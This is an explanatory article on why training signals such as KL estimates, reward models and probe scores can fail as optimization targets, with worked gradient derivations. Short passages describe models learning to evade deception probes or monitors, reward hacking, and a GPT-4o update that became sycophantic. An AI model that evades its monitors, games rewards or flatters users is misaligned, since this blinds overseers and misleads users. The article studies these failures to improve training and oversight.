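# Why a quantity that is good to monitor can be a bad thing to train on

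## What does it mean to monitor a quantity, and to train on it?

Developers of large language models compute many numbers while a model trains. Monitoring a quantity means computing it so that people can read it and act on it, for example by fixing a bug or stopping the run. Training on a quantity means letting software adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to push the quantity up or down. Many quantities are used for both, but some that work well for monitoring work badly as training targets. The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage covers only some of the cases, because basic calculus gives reasons why even a measurement with no errors to exploit can fail as a target.

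### The numbers on a training dashboard

A simple training dashboard might plot reward, KL divergence, a probe score and test accuracy. Real dashboards plot more. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a popular open-source training tool, lists about twenty metrics, including the average reward, its spread and response length.

All four curves describe a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. For example, a toy model might answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. The reference policy is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy that developers saved before training. In this example, the reference policy gives each answer half the time.

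The reward is a grade for a response, say 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, so the toy model's average reward is 0.8. Reinforcement learning raises this average by sampling responses from the model, grading them with a program, and updating the model to make responses with above-average grades more likely.

When no program can check an answer, developers often grade it with a reward model, a network trained on choices that people (or another AI) made between pairs of responses. The model gives each response a single score, and the difference between two scores predicts the choice, so a response that scores 2 should be chosen over one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. As OpenAI explains, people must check a response carefully to tell whether it is helpful or accurate, so developers train on a proxy for their judgment that takes less effort to obtain.

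Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it can be computed in two directions. Reverse KL, written KL(π‖π_ref), averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to a response. For the toy model that is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Forward KL, written KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses and comes to 0.22. (Some papers swap the two names.) The difference grows as the policy becomes more certain. If the toy model answered Canberra 99.9% of the time, reverse KL would be 0.69 and forward KL 2.76. Forward KL rises without limit as the policy's probability of giving a response approaches zero, if the reference policy still gives that response.

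Developers use reverse KL both for monitoring and for training. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. They can also multiply KL by a weight β and subtract it from the reward, so that the policy gets less reward when it drifts away from the reference policy. Developers can do either without the other. Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B in which β was 0 and the developers still logged KL, over about a million training episodes. Hugging Face's trainer also sets β to 0 by default, but then it logs no KL. By 2026 the teams behind the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had left the KL penalty out of their training.

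A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values computed as the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations at each token by a list of weights, averages the results over the text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. Developers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as requests for help with cyberattacks and ordinary programming requests. "Monitor" is a broader term for any system that checks a model's text or internals for some property. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) distinguishes text monitors, in which a second language model reads the first model's inputs and outputs, from activation monitors, which is another name for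 probes.

Test accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Developers keep those questions out of the training data to measure how well the model answers questions it was not trained on.

### Estimates and their errors

A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so most of these curves show estimates. An estimator is a formula that turns samples into a guess at an unknown quantity. For reverse KL, the simplest one is log(π/π_ref) for a single sampled response. In the toy case it gives 0.47 when the sample is Canberra and −0.92 when the sample is Sydney. Neither is close to the true value of 0.19, but the estimator is unbiased, which means that it equals the true value on average.

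Variance measures how widely the individual guesses scatter around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.55 here, almost three times the quantity itself. Averaging over 100 responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.055.

Bias is error that averaging more samples does not remove. Suppose ten saved versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. Each score is an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, but the highest of the ten will average about 77%. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version and reports its score as its accuracy therefore overstates that accuracy by about seven points on average.

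### Loss, gradient and stop-gradient

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. When a model learns from ordinary text, its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If the only parameter is x and the loss is x², the gradient at x = 3 is 6. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from x moves x to 2.4 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76.

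Software computes these slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation in the program that produced the loss. The result is the derivative of the program as the developer wrote it, which may not be the derivative the developer intended. A stop-gradient instruction, also known as "detach", leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when differentiating. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, the gradient of x² at x = 3 is 6. With a stop-gradient on x, the value of x² is still 9, but the gradient is 0.

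JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives a more realistic example. A program learns to predict future rewards, and its loss compares a prediction with a target that depends on the same three parameters. Automatic differentiation of the whole formula gives the gradient (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), the update the learning algorithm calls for. A dashboard would show the same loss for both versions, but they push the first parameter in opposite directions.

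Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a constant too. In *Q&A 2* of the same course, Lambert explains that the advantage, the amount by which a response does better than average, only scales the update. The software differentiates the log-probability of the response, not the advantage. Developers can therefore train on a number such as a KL estimate either by putting it in the loss and differentiating it directly, or by putting it in the reward, where it acts as a constant.

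### Two lists of requirements

A number that people will only read should meet four conditions:

- It is right on average, or its bias is small enough to ignore.
- It is steady. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many developers of training software rely on, asks for low variance alongside lack of bias, and compares three estimates of reverse KL (k1, k2 and k3) on both counts.
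- It is readable. KL can never be negative, yet as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out, the simple sampled estimate sometimes is, and a curve that dips below zero is hard to interpret.
- It tracks what it stands for on the cases that the model now meets. This can fail without any training on the number: Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted to short inputs generalized poorly to long ones.

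A number that software will train on has to meet a different set:

- Its gradient points the right way, so that a step along it changes the true quantity as the developer intends.
- The gradient is large enough, relative to the noise, for the model to learn from it.
- The tie between the number and what it stands for survives the changes that training makes.

The lists differ because a quantity used for monitoring only has to be accurate about the model as it is when measured. A training signal has to rank that model correctly against slightly different ones, and keep doing so for every model that training produces.

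### Four ways to fail

The simplest way training on an estimate can fail is that its gradient is wrong. The log-ratio estimate of reverse KL is unbiased, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its gradient is biased when developers put the estimate in the loss, though not when they put it in the reward. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio for each sample and the probability of drawing that sample, so the true gradient has two terms. Differentiating the estimate directly keeps only the log-ratio term.

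A number can also be accurate and give almost no gradient. The method in Hugging Face's trainer, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.75, and the model learns from the differences between the correct responses, which score 0.25 above average, and the others, which score 0.75 below. If all eight are wrong, the average of 0 is accurate, but no response differs from it, so the rewards for that prompt produce no update. The trainer logs the share of such prompts as a separate metric. Differentiating accuracy directly leads to a similar problem. A model that always gives its most likely answer scores the same whether it assigns Canberra a probability of 0.60 or 0.61, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

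With exploited errors, the gradient is sound but the score itself is flawed. Every reward model misjudges some responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score high by mistake. The result can be overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it. It had done well on OpenAI's benchmarks and test users had preferred it, but no evaluation tracked flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

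The remaining failure is that developers lose an independent check on the model. A probe for deception is useful because its score is evidence from outside the training process. Once developers reward the model for a low score, a low score may mean that the model has stopped deceiving or that it has learned to deceive in ways the probe misses, and developers can't tell which from the score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off for models that earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. A monitor's penalty must be large enough to discourage the behaviour, but if it dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor.

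Training on a probe does not always teach a model to evade it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used a probe to provide the reward, but ran it on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training could not change, and added constraints to keep the text natural. The model learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probe, though the paper acknowledges that further optimization might change this. Even a good result like this has to be confirmed with another measurement. In an experiment Lambert describes, Anthropic made such a check possible by splitting its preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. It trained the policy against one reward model and kept the other for scoring.

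A number can have a wrong or missing gradient even when it measures exactly what it should. These are calculus problems, and a developer can often find them by working out the gradient by hand. The developer can fix them by changing how the number is used in training, for example by moving a KL estimate from the loss to the reward, or by replacing accuracy with a smoother quantity that rises along with it.

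Selecting for a high score can exploit errors in the measurement and stop it from serving as an independent check, even when no gradient is used. The developer who picked the highest-scoring of ten equally good models got a score seven points too high because of that choice alone. Training selects among far more than ten candidates, and a more exact derivative would only lead it sooner to errors that inflate the score. To address these problems, a developer has to improve the measurement, limit how strongly training optimizes it, or keep a second measurement that has had no influence on training.

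## Why can a correct estimate have the wrong gradient?

The log-ratio estimate of reverse KL has a biased gradient when used in the loss because automatic differentiation misses the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. The same can happen with any measurement averaged over a model's own responses.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let θ stand for the parameters, π(y) for the probability of response y, and f(y, θ) for the measurement. The average is a sum over all possible responses:

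E[f] = Σ π(y) f(y, θ)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ:

∇E[f] = Σ π(y) ∇f(y, θ) + Σ f(y, θ) ∇π(y)

The sum with ∇f is an average over the policy's responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The sum with ∇π lacks the factor π(y) that would make it an average. But the derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), and ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this restores the missing factor:

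∇E[f] = E[∇f] + E[f ∇log π]

The pathwise term, E[∇f], is the effect of changing the formula while the samples stay fixed. The score-function term, E[f ∇log π], is the effect of making some samples more likely and others less. Its name comes from statistics, where ∇log π is called the score function. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive both terms and point out that the score-function term needs only the values of f, not its derivative. This is why reinforcement learning works with rewards from a grading program that nobody can differentiate.

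A program that estimates E[f] first draws a response and then computes f from it. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) states the usual convention of taking the gradient of any sampling operation as 0. Automatic differentiation therefore ignores how the parameters affect which response is drawn. It returns ∇f for the sampled response, and averaging over more samples only brings the result closer to the pathwise term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) concludes that an estimate with an unbiased value can have a biased gradient.

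The exception is when the sample is a smooth function of the parameters. To sample from a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1, a program can draw noise ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and return x = θ + ε. If the measurement is x², its average is θ² + 1, with gradient 2θ. Automatic differentiation gives 2(θ + ε), which also averages 2θ. This technique, called reparameterization, moves θ out of the probabilities and into the formula for the sample. It only works if the measurement changes continuously with θ for any fixed noise. A language model's choice of token doesn't change continuously, because a small change in θ either leaves the token as it was or switches it to a different one.

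### A coin example

Suppose a policy answers A with probability p and B otherwise. Its only parameter is a logit x, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p). A scores 1 and B scores 0.

The average score over many samples is an unbiased estimate of p, so a developer could plot it to monitor training. Automatic differentiation gives this average a gradient of 0, because each sampled score is a constant, either 1 or 0. The true gradient of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.8.

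The entire gradient comes from the score-function term. As x increases, the log-probability of A changes at a rate of 1 − p and the log-probability of B at a rate of −p. Multiplying each rate by the score and averaging gives p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p), which is p(1 − p). When p is 0.8, each sampled A contributes 0.2 and each B contributes 0, for an average of 0.16.

A developer who trained on the automatic gradient here would soon notice that the model wasn't changing. The mistake is harder to spot when the pathwise term isn't zero, because the model does change, but not as the developer intended.

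### Terms that average to zero

Statisticians often reduce the noise in an estimate by adding a control variate, a term with a known average, usually zero. For the coin, let y be the sampled score. The difference y − p averages zero whatever p is, so y − c(y − p) is an unbiased estimate of p for any constant c. The table gives the results for p = 0.8, where the true gradient is 0.16.

| c | Value if A | Value if B | Average value | Standard deviation | Automatic gradient |
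|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

All five estimates equal p on average, but their gradients range from pointing in the wrong direction to being twice as large as they should be. The estimates with c = 0 and c = 2 have the same variance, so checking bias and variance would give a developer no reason to prefer either.

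The two-term identity explains this. If a term g averages zero for every θ, its average never changes, so the gradient of that average is zero:

E[∇g] + E[g ∇log π] = 0

The two parts of the gradient cancel, but neither has to be zero. For y − p, the pathwise part is −p(1 − p) and the score-function part is p(1 − p). Automatic differentiation keeps only the pathwise part, so it returns −p(1 − p) instead of zero. A developer who changes an estimate only to make a plot less noisy can therefore change the training step too.

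The gradient is right at c = 1 only because the estimate then equals p for every sample, so differentiating it leaves out no effect of sampling. Control variates for language models rarely remove all the noise, and their pathwise part can be the gradient of a different quantity. Schulman's k3 estimate of reverse KL contains a control variate, and Tang and Munos show that differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL.

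Reinforcement learning can safely use terms that average zero because it adds them to the gradient estimate after differentiation. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and ∇log π averages zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its course on reinforcement learning, uses this fact to justify baselines, which developers subtract from the reward to reduce noise. If p is 0.2 and the baseline is a constant 0.2, each A contributes 0.64 to the gradient estimate and each B contributes 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

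### The Wasserstein distance

Earlier work on generative models found that sampling can also make a gradient wrong when no score-function term is missing. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it depends on how far off a guess is. If a song came out in 1986, a guess of 1985 has a smaller Wasserstein distance from the truth than a guess of 1930.

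*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of computing the Wasserstein distance from a batch of data instead of the full distribution. The data are fixed, so changing the model doesn't change which samples are drawn. The gradient is biased because the model's average distance to a batch differs from its distance to the full distribution.

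Their theorem concerns coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of q. The Wasserstein distance between the two is |0.6 − q|, which is smallest at q = 0.6. With batches of one toss, the measured distance is 1 − q after heads and q after tails, which averages 0.6 − 0.2q. This average falls as q rises, so training on it pushes the model towards predicting heads every time. The average is also wrong as an estimate, because at q = 0.6 it is 0.48 while the true distance is 0.

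Larger batches help, but for every batch size, some coin causes the same failure. If a coin lands heads 99.5% of the time, about 61% of batches of 100 tosses contain only heads, and the average batch distance is again lowest at q = 1.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed using the Cramér distance instead, which is based on squared differences between cumulative probabilities. For the 60% coin it is (0.6 − q)². Computing it from batches adds, on average, the variance of the batch's share of heads, which is 0.24 for single tosses. Because this variance doesn't depend on q, the average value is too high by a constant, but the average gradient is exactly right. In one experiment, Bellemare and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the year of a song from 90 features of the recording. The network trained on the Cramér distance had the smallest error in years. It also had a lower batch Wasserstein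 loss than the network trained on that loss.

The result mattered for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images while a second network, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) filled a gap in the proof for the energy distance, the multivariate form of the Cramér distance, and narrowed the claim. When the critic is fixed, the generator's gradients are unbiased both for Wasserstein GANs and for GANs that use a family of distances including the energy distance. When the critic has learned from samples, the gradients are biased in both cases, compared with those from an ideal critic with unlimited data.

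Another response was to change the objective. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (2019) and its extension, *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021), minimize the average distance between batches and prove that the sampled gradients of this average are unbiased. But this objective can favour worse images. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) found that a generator that output actual images from the dataset would have a worse batch distance than one that output only the centres of clusters of images, which look blurry. GANs that approximated the batch distance more closely also produced worse images. The paper attributes this both to the sampling problem and to the distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel.

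### Tighter bounds and noisier gradients

A gradient can also be right on average but too noisy to use. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) found this in models with two networks. The generative network produces an image from hidden variables, and the inference network guesses which hidden variables produced a given image. Computing the model's probability for an image would mean summing over every value of the hidden variables, so developers train on a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. Averaging over K guesses inside the logarithm makes the bound tighter, so it measures the quality of the generative network more accurately.

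The inference network only affects how tight the bound is. As K grows, the bound approaches the true log-probability regardless of the inference network, so the average gradient for that network shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The gradient's standard deviation shrinks more slowly, as 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by its standard deviation, therefore falls as 1/√K.

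If a program averages M independent estimates, each with K guesses, the ratio scales as follows when K is large:

- inference network: √(M/K)
- generative network: √(MK)

Raising K from 1 to 100 cuts the inference network's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of ten. Restoring it requires M = 100, for a total of 10,000 guesses per image. In a small test problem, once K was large, the inference network's gradient estimates were about as likely to be positive as negative, so each training step was almost random.

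Rainforth and colleagues then trained models on images of handwritten digits. Training both networks on the bound with 64 guesses per image gave a test score of −86.11 on that bound, where higher is better. The score on that same bound rose to −85.68 when they used it to train only the generative network, and trained the inference network on the average of four looser bounds with 16 guesses each.

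Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* that the problem came from the usual way of estimating the gradient, not necessarily from the bound. The gradient has to shrink as K grows, but its noise can shrink faster. They applied reparameterization a second time, to a noisy part of the formula that resembles a score-function term. The new estimator gives the same gradient on average, and its signal-to-noise ratio grows as √K for both networks.

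They also found an error in an earlier remedy. Roeder and colleagues had dropped the noisy term because its average is zero when K = 1. The average is generally not zero when K is larger, so dropping the term biases the gradient. Daudel and Roueff later proved in *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2024) that reparameterizing twice is better than doing so once.

Reparameterization isn't available for discrete choices such as tokens, but score-function estimators can be used instead. In *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026) showed that the signal-to-noise ratio of standard score-function estimators has the same 1/√K decline, and traced it to the choice of control variate. A different choice makes the ratio grow as √K without changing the average gradient. But a higher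 ratio did not guarantee better training. In a simple test, their best estimators ended closer to the correct answer with 10 samples than with 100. Tucker and colleagues point out that the ratio can also hide bias. An estimator that always returns the same number has no noise, so its ratio is infinite even if the number is wrong.

### Losses with a useful gradient and a meaningless value

A number can also be good to train on but useless to monitor. For the coin, a program can multiply the log-probability of the sampled answer, log π, by the answer's score, f, with a stop-gradient on the score. Differentiating the product gives f ∇log π, whose average is the score-function term. Schulman and colleagues call such a function a surrogate loss. If the score also depends directly on the parameters, adding it to the surrogate without the stop-gradient supplies the pathwise term, and automatic differentiation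 gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

The surrogate's value doesn't track performance. For the coin, it averages p log p, which is −0.23 when p is 0.1, −0.37 when p is 0.4, and −0.23 again when p is about 0.73. Its gradient correctly raises p throughout, but a developer who watched only the surrogate's value couldn't tell a policy that picks A 10% of the time from one that picks it 73% of the time.

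An alternative from the same paper replaces the log-probability with π/π_old, where π_old is a stop-gradient copy of the current probability. This surrogate has the right gradient, and because the ratio always equals 1, its value is the average score. Subtracting the average score as a baseline removes that information, since the surrogate then averages zero for every p. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so on a fresh batch where every response counts equally, this part of the loss is zero whether the model solves 10% of its problems or 90%.

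The loss can be misleading if a program takes several steps on one batch. When a sampled response has a below-average reward, the log-probability form of the loss falls without limit as the probability of that response approaches zero, whatever happens to responses outside the batch. OpenAI says the value of the loss "means nothing" and warns that it can go to minus infinity while performance collapses. It advises developers to watch the average total reward per episode, called the average return.

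## Which estimates of KL divergence report well, and which train well?

Software for training language models commonly estimates reverse KL with one of three formulas, k1, k2 or k3, which Schulman compared in his 2020 post. k3 is usually the best for plotting, and only k2 has a biased value. However, only k2 has the right gradient when used in a loss, and only k1 works in a reward. A developer who picks the estimate that is best for plotting can therefore train the model on the wrong quantity.

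### Schulman's comparison

Schulman treated KL as a number to compute. Many programs store only the log-probability of each sampled response, not the whole distribution, so they can't calculate KL exactly. He considered this a reasonable simplification when KL is just a diagnostic, as it often is in reinforcement learning. Let r be π_ref/π, the reference policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's own. The three estimates are:

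k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first is the unbiased log-ratio estimate from earlier. It is negative for about half of all samples, so its positive and negative values mostly cancel when summed.

Schulman had used k2 in his own code. It squares the log-ratio, so every sample is nonnegative and measures how far apart the two policies are. The average of k2 differs from reverse KL, but near the reference policy both grow at the same rate, with the square of the distance between the two policies.

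Schulman built k3 by adding a control variate to k1. Over the policy's samples, r averages Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. So r − 1 averages zero, and −log r + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL for every constant λ. The λ with the lowest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1 so that the estimate, k3 = (r − 1) − log r, can't be negative. The line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

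He tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. The true KL is 0.005 when the means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The table shows each estimate's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimate | Bias, KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL 0.005 | Bias, KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
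| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL is 0.005, a developer would need 40,000 samples with k1 but only about 200 with k3 to bring the estimate's standard deviation down to 10% of the true value. When the true KL is 0.5, the developer would need 400 samples with k1 and 290 with k3. Schulman wrote that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2, but he compared only the values of the estimates, not their gradients.

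### How k3 moved into the loss

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. Until then the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which developers put k1 in the reward by subtracting β log(π/π_ref) at each token. GRPO instead adds β times k3 to the loss and differentiates that term directly.

DeepSeek's researchers took KL out of the reward to avoid complicating the advantage, which GRPO calculates by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They chose k3 because it is "guaranteed to be positive" and unbiased, citing Schulman for the second point.

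The first reason has some merit. Suppose that all eight responses in a group are correct. If the KL penalty were part of the reward, only the penalty would differ between them. Dividing by the standard deviation would then cancel β, so even a tiny penalty would produce a full-sized update. The second reason concerns only the estimate's value, which the loss doesn't use.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β set to 0.04 and 64 responses to each question. The trained model beat its starting point on every benchmark in the paper, so the scores showed no sign of a problem with the penalty.

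Others adopted the design. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists the penalty's place in the loss as one of GRPO's distinguishing features, though it notes other versions exist. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) still justifies k3 by its lower variance and non-negative values, which it says both help stabilize training.

### Gradients in the loss

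DeepSeek updated its model once per batch, so the samples always came from the current policy. The derivations below also assume this. They use the earlier result that the full gradient is the sum of a pathwise term and a score-function term, and that automatic differentiation returns only the pathwise term.

The target is the true gradient of reverse KL. The reference policy is fixed, so ∇log r = −∇log π and the pathwise term of k1 is the average of ∇log π, which is zero. The score-function term is all that remains:

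∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[−log r ∇log π]

Each sample's log-ratio sets how strongly this gradient changes the response's probability, and in which direction. Training on it makes a response less likely if the policy gives it more often than the reference does, and more likely if the policy gives it less often.

With k1 in the loss, automatic differentiation returns ∇log π for each sample. This gradient averages to zero and doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the penalty only adds noise to training.

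With k2 in the loss, the chain rule gives log r ∇log r, which equals −log r ∇log π. The average of this is exactly the true gradient of reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself. This works because automatic differentiation leaves out the score-function term. The full gradient of average k2 includes that term and would be wrong for reverse KL.

With k3 in the loss, the extra ingredient is ∇r = −r ∇log π, so each sample contributes (1 − r)∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average. What is left is:

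E[−r ∇log π] = −Σ π × (π_ref/π) ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π

Forward KL is Σ π_ref (log π_ref − log π), and its gradient equals the expected gradient of k3 under π. A developer who differentiates k3 therefore minimizes forward KL, whatever the penalty is called.

The same steps show that, for any λ, the average gradient of −log r + λ(r − 1) is λ times the gradient of forward KL, because the −log r part contributes nothing on average. When the estimate is only reported, λ doesn't change its average, but in a loss λ multiplies the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to 2 doubles the pull towards the reference policy, setting it to 0 removes the pull, and a negative λ pushes the policy away. Tang and Munos call the regularization from k3 "completely incidental", because all of it comes from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise. They classify such code as a bug rather than a design choice,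 though a developer who wanted to limit forward KL could still use k3 on purpose.

Papers use "reverse KL" for opposite directions. Tang and Munos use it for KL(π_ref‖π), which this section calls forward KL, so that is what they mean when they write that k3 minimizes reverse KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for KL(π‖π_ref). The two papers agree on the mathematics. The safest way to compare papers is to check which distribution the average is taken over.

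### Gradients in the reward

An estimate in the reward acts as a constant that multiplies ∇log π, so it supplies only a score-function term. For k1 that term is E[−log r ∇log π], which is the true gradient, so the older PPO practice was right. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent for each sample as well as on average. In practice the two can differ because developers often normalize rewards but not losses.

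For k3 the term is E[(r − 1 − log r)∇log π]. The −log r part gives the gradient of reverse KL. The −1 part averages zero. The r part averages Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is minus the gradient of forward KL. Altogether:

E[k3 ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

A penalty with this gradient pushes reverse KL down and forward KL up. Near the reference policy, the two effects almost cancel, so the penalty does very little. Further away, the push to raise forward KL can be stronger, and the penalty then pushes the policy even further from the reference.

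### A worked example

The earlier toy model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, while the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The ratio r is 0.625 for Canberra and 2.5 for Sydney.

If the only parameter is the logit of Canberra, raising it changes the log-probability of Canberra at a rate of 0.2 and that of Sydney at −0.8. A method that multiplies ∇log π by a coefficient c then has an average gradient of 0.8 × 0.2 × c(Canberra) − 0.2 × 0.8 × c(Sydney), or 0.16 times the difference between the two coefficients. For the true gradient, the coefficients are 0.470 and −0.916, which gives 0.222. This is positive, so a step that reduces the penalty lowers the logit and moves the model back towards 50/50.

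| Estimate | Canberra | Sydney | Average | Standard deviation | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | 0.124 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| True KL | | | 0.193 | | 0.222 | 0.222 |

k3 is clearly the best estimate of the KL value. It has the right average, it is never negative, and its standard deviation is about a third of k1's. But its gradient is 35% too large when it is used in the loss, and has the wrong sign when it is used in the reward. These two gradients, 0.300 and −0.078, add up to the correct gradient of 0.222, as they must for an unbiased estimate.

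The model says Sydney less often than the reference policy does, so it has to say Sydney more to get closer to the reference. k1 is negative for Sydney, and subtracting a negative penalty from the reward gives a bonus of 0.92β, which encourages the model to say it. k1 works in the reward because it can be negative, even though this makes it awkward to plot. k3 causes the sign error because it can't be negative. It penalizes Sydney by 0.58β and Canberra by only 0.10β, so the model learns to say Sydney even less. k2 fails in the reward for the same reason.

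With this reference policy, using k3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign for every policy except 50/50, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. The push also gets stronger as the model drifts. The gradient is −0.003 when the model outputs Canberra 60% of the time and −0.44 when it outputs Canberra 99% of the time.

### A different optimum

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the reference policy and positive otherwise, so minimizing either penalty alone would lead to the reference policy. Developers combine the penalty with a reward, though, and then the two penalties lead to different policies.

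Let R(y) be the reward for response y. The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times reverse KL is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times forward KL, as Tang and Munos explain, is:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

Here c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. We get both formulas by setting the slope of the objective to zero for each response. The slope of reverse KL contains log π, which leads to an exponential, and the slope of forward KL contains 1/π, which leads to a fraction.

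Suppose Canberra earns a reward of 1 and Sydney 0. The table shows how often the best policy says Canberra under each penalty.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% |

With a strong penalty, the two policies are similar. With a weak one, the first gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 attempts, and the second, which is trained with forward KL, about once in 21. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving an answer that the reference policy gives falls to zero, so a policy trained with this penalty keeps some probability on bad answers. That could be useful to a developer who wants to preserve variety, but the formula in most papers uses a different penalty.

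Choosing a different β doesn't fix this in general. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If a developer sets β separately for each penalty so that the best answer has a 76% probability, the worst answer has a 4.8% probability under reverse KL and 8.6% under forward KL.

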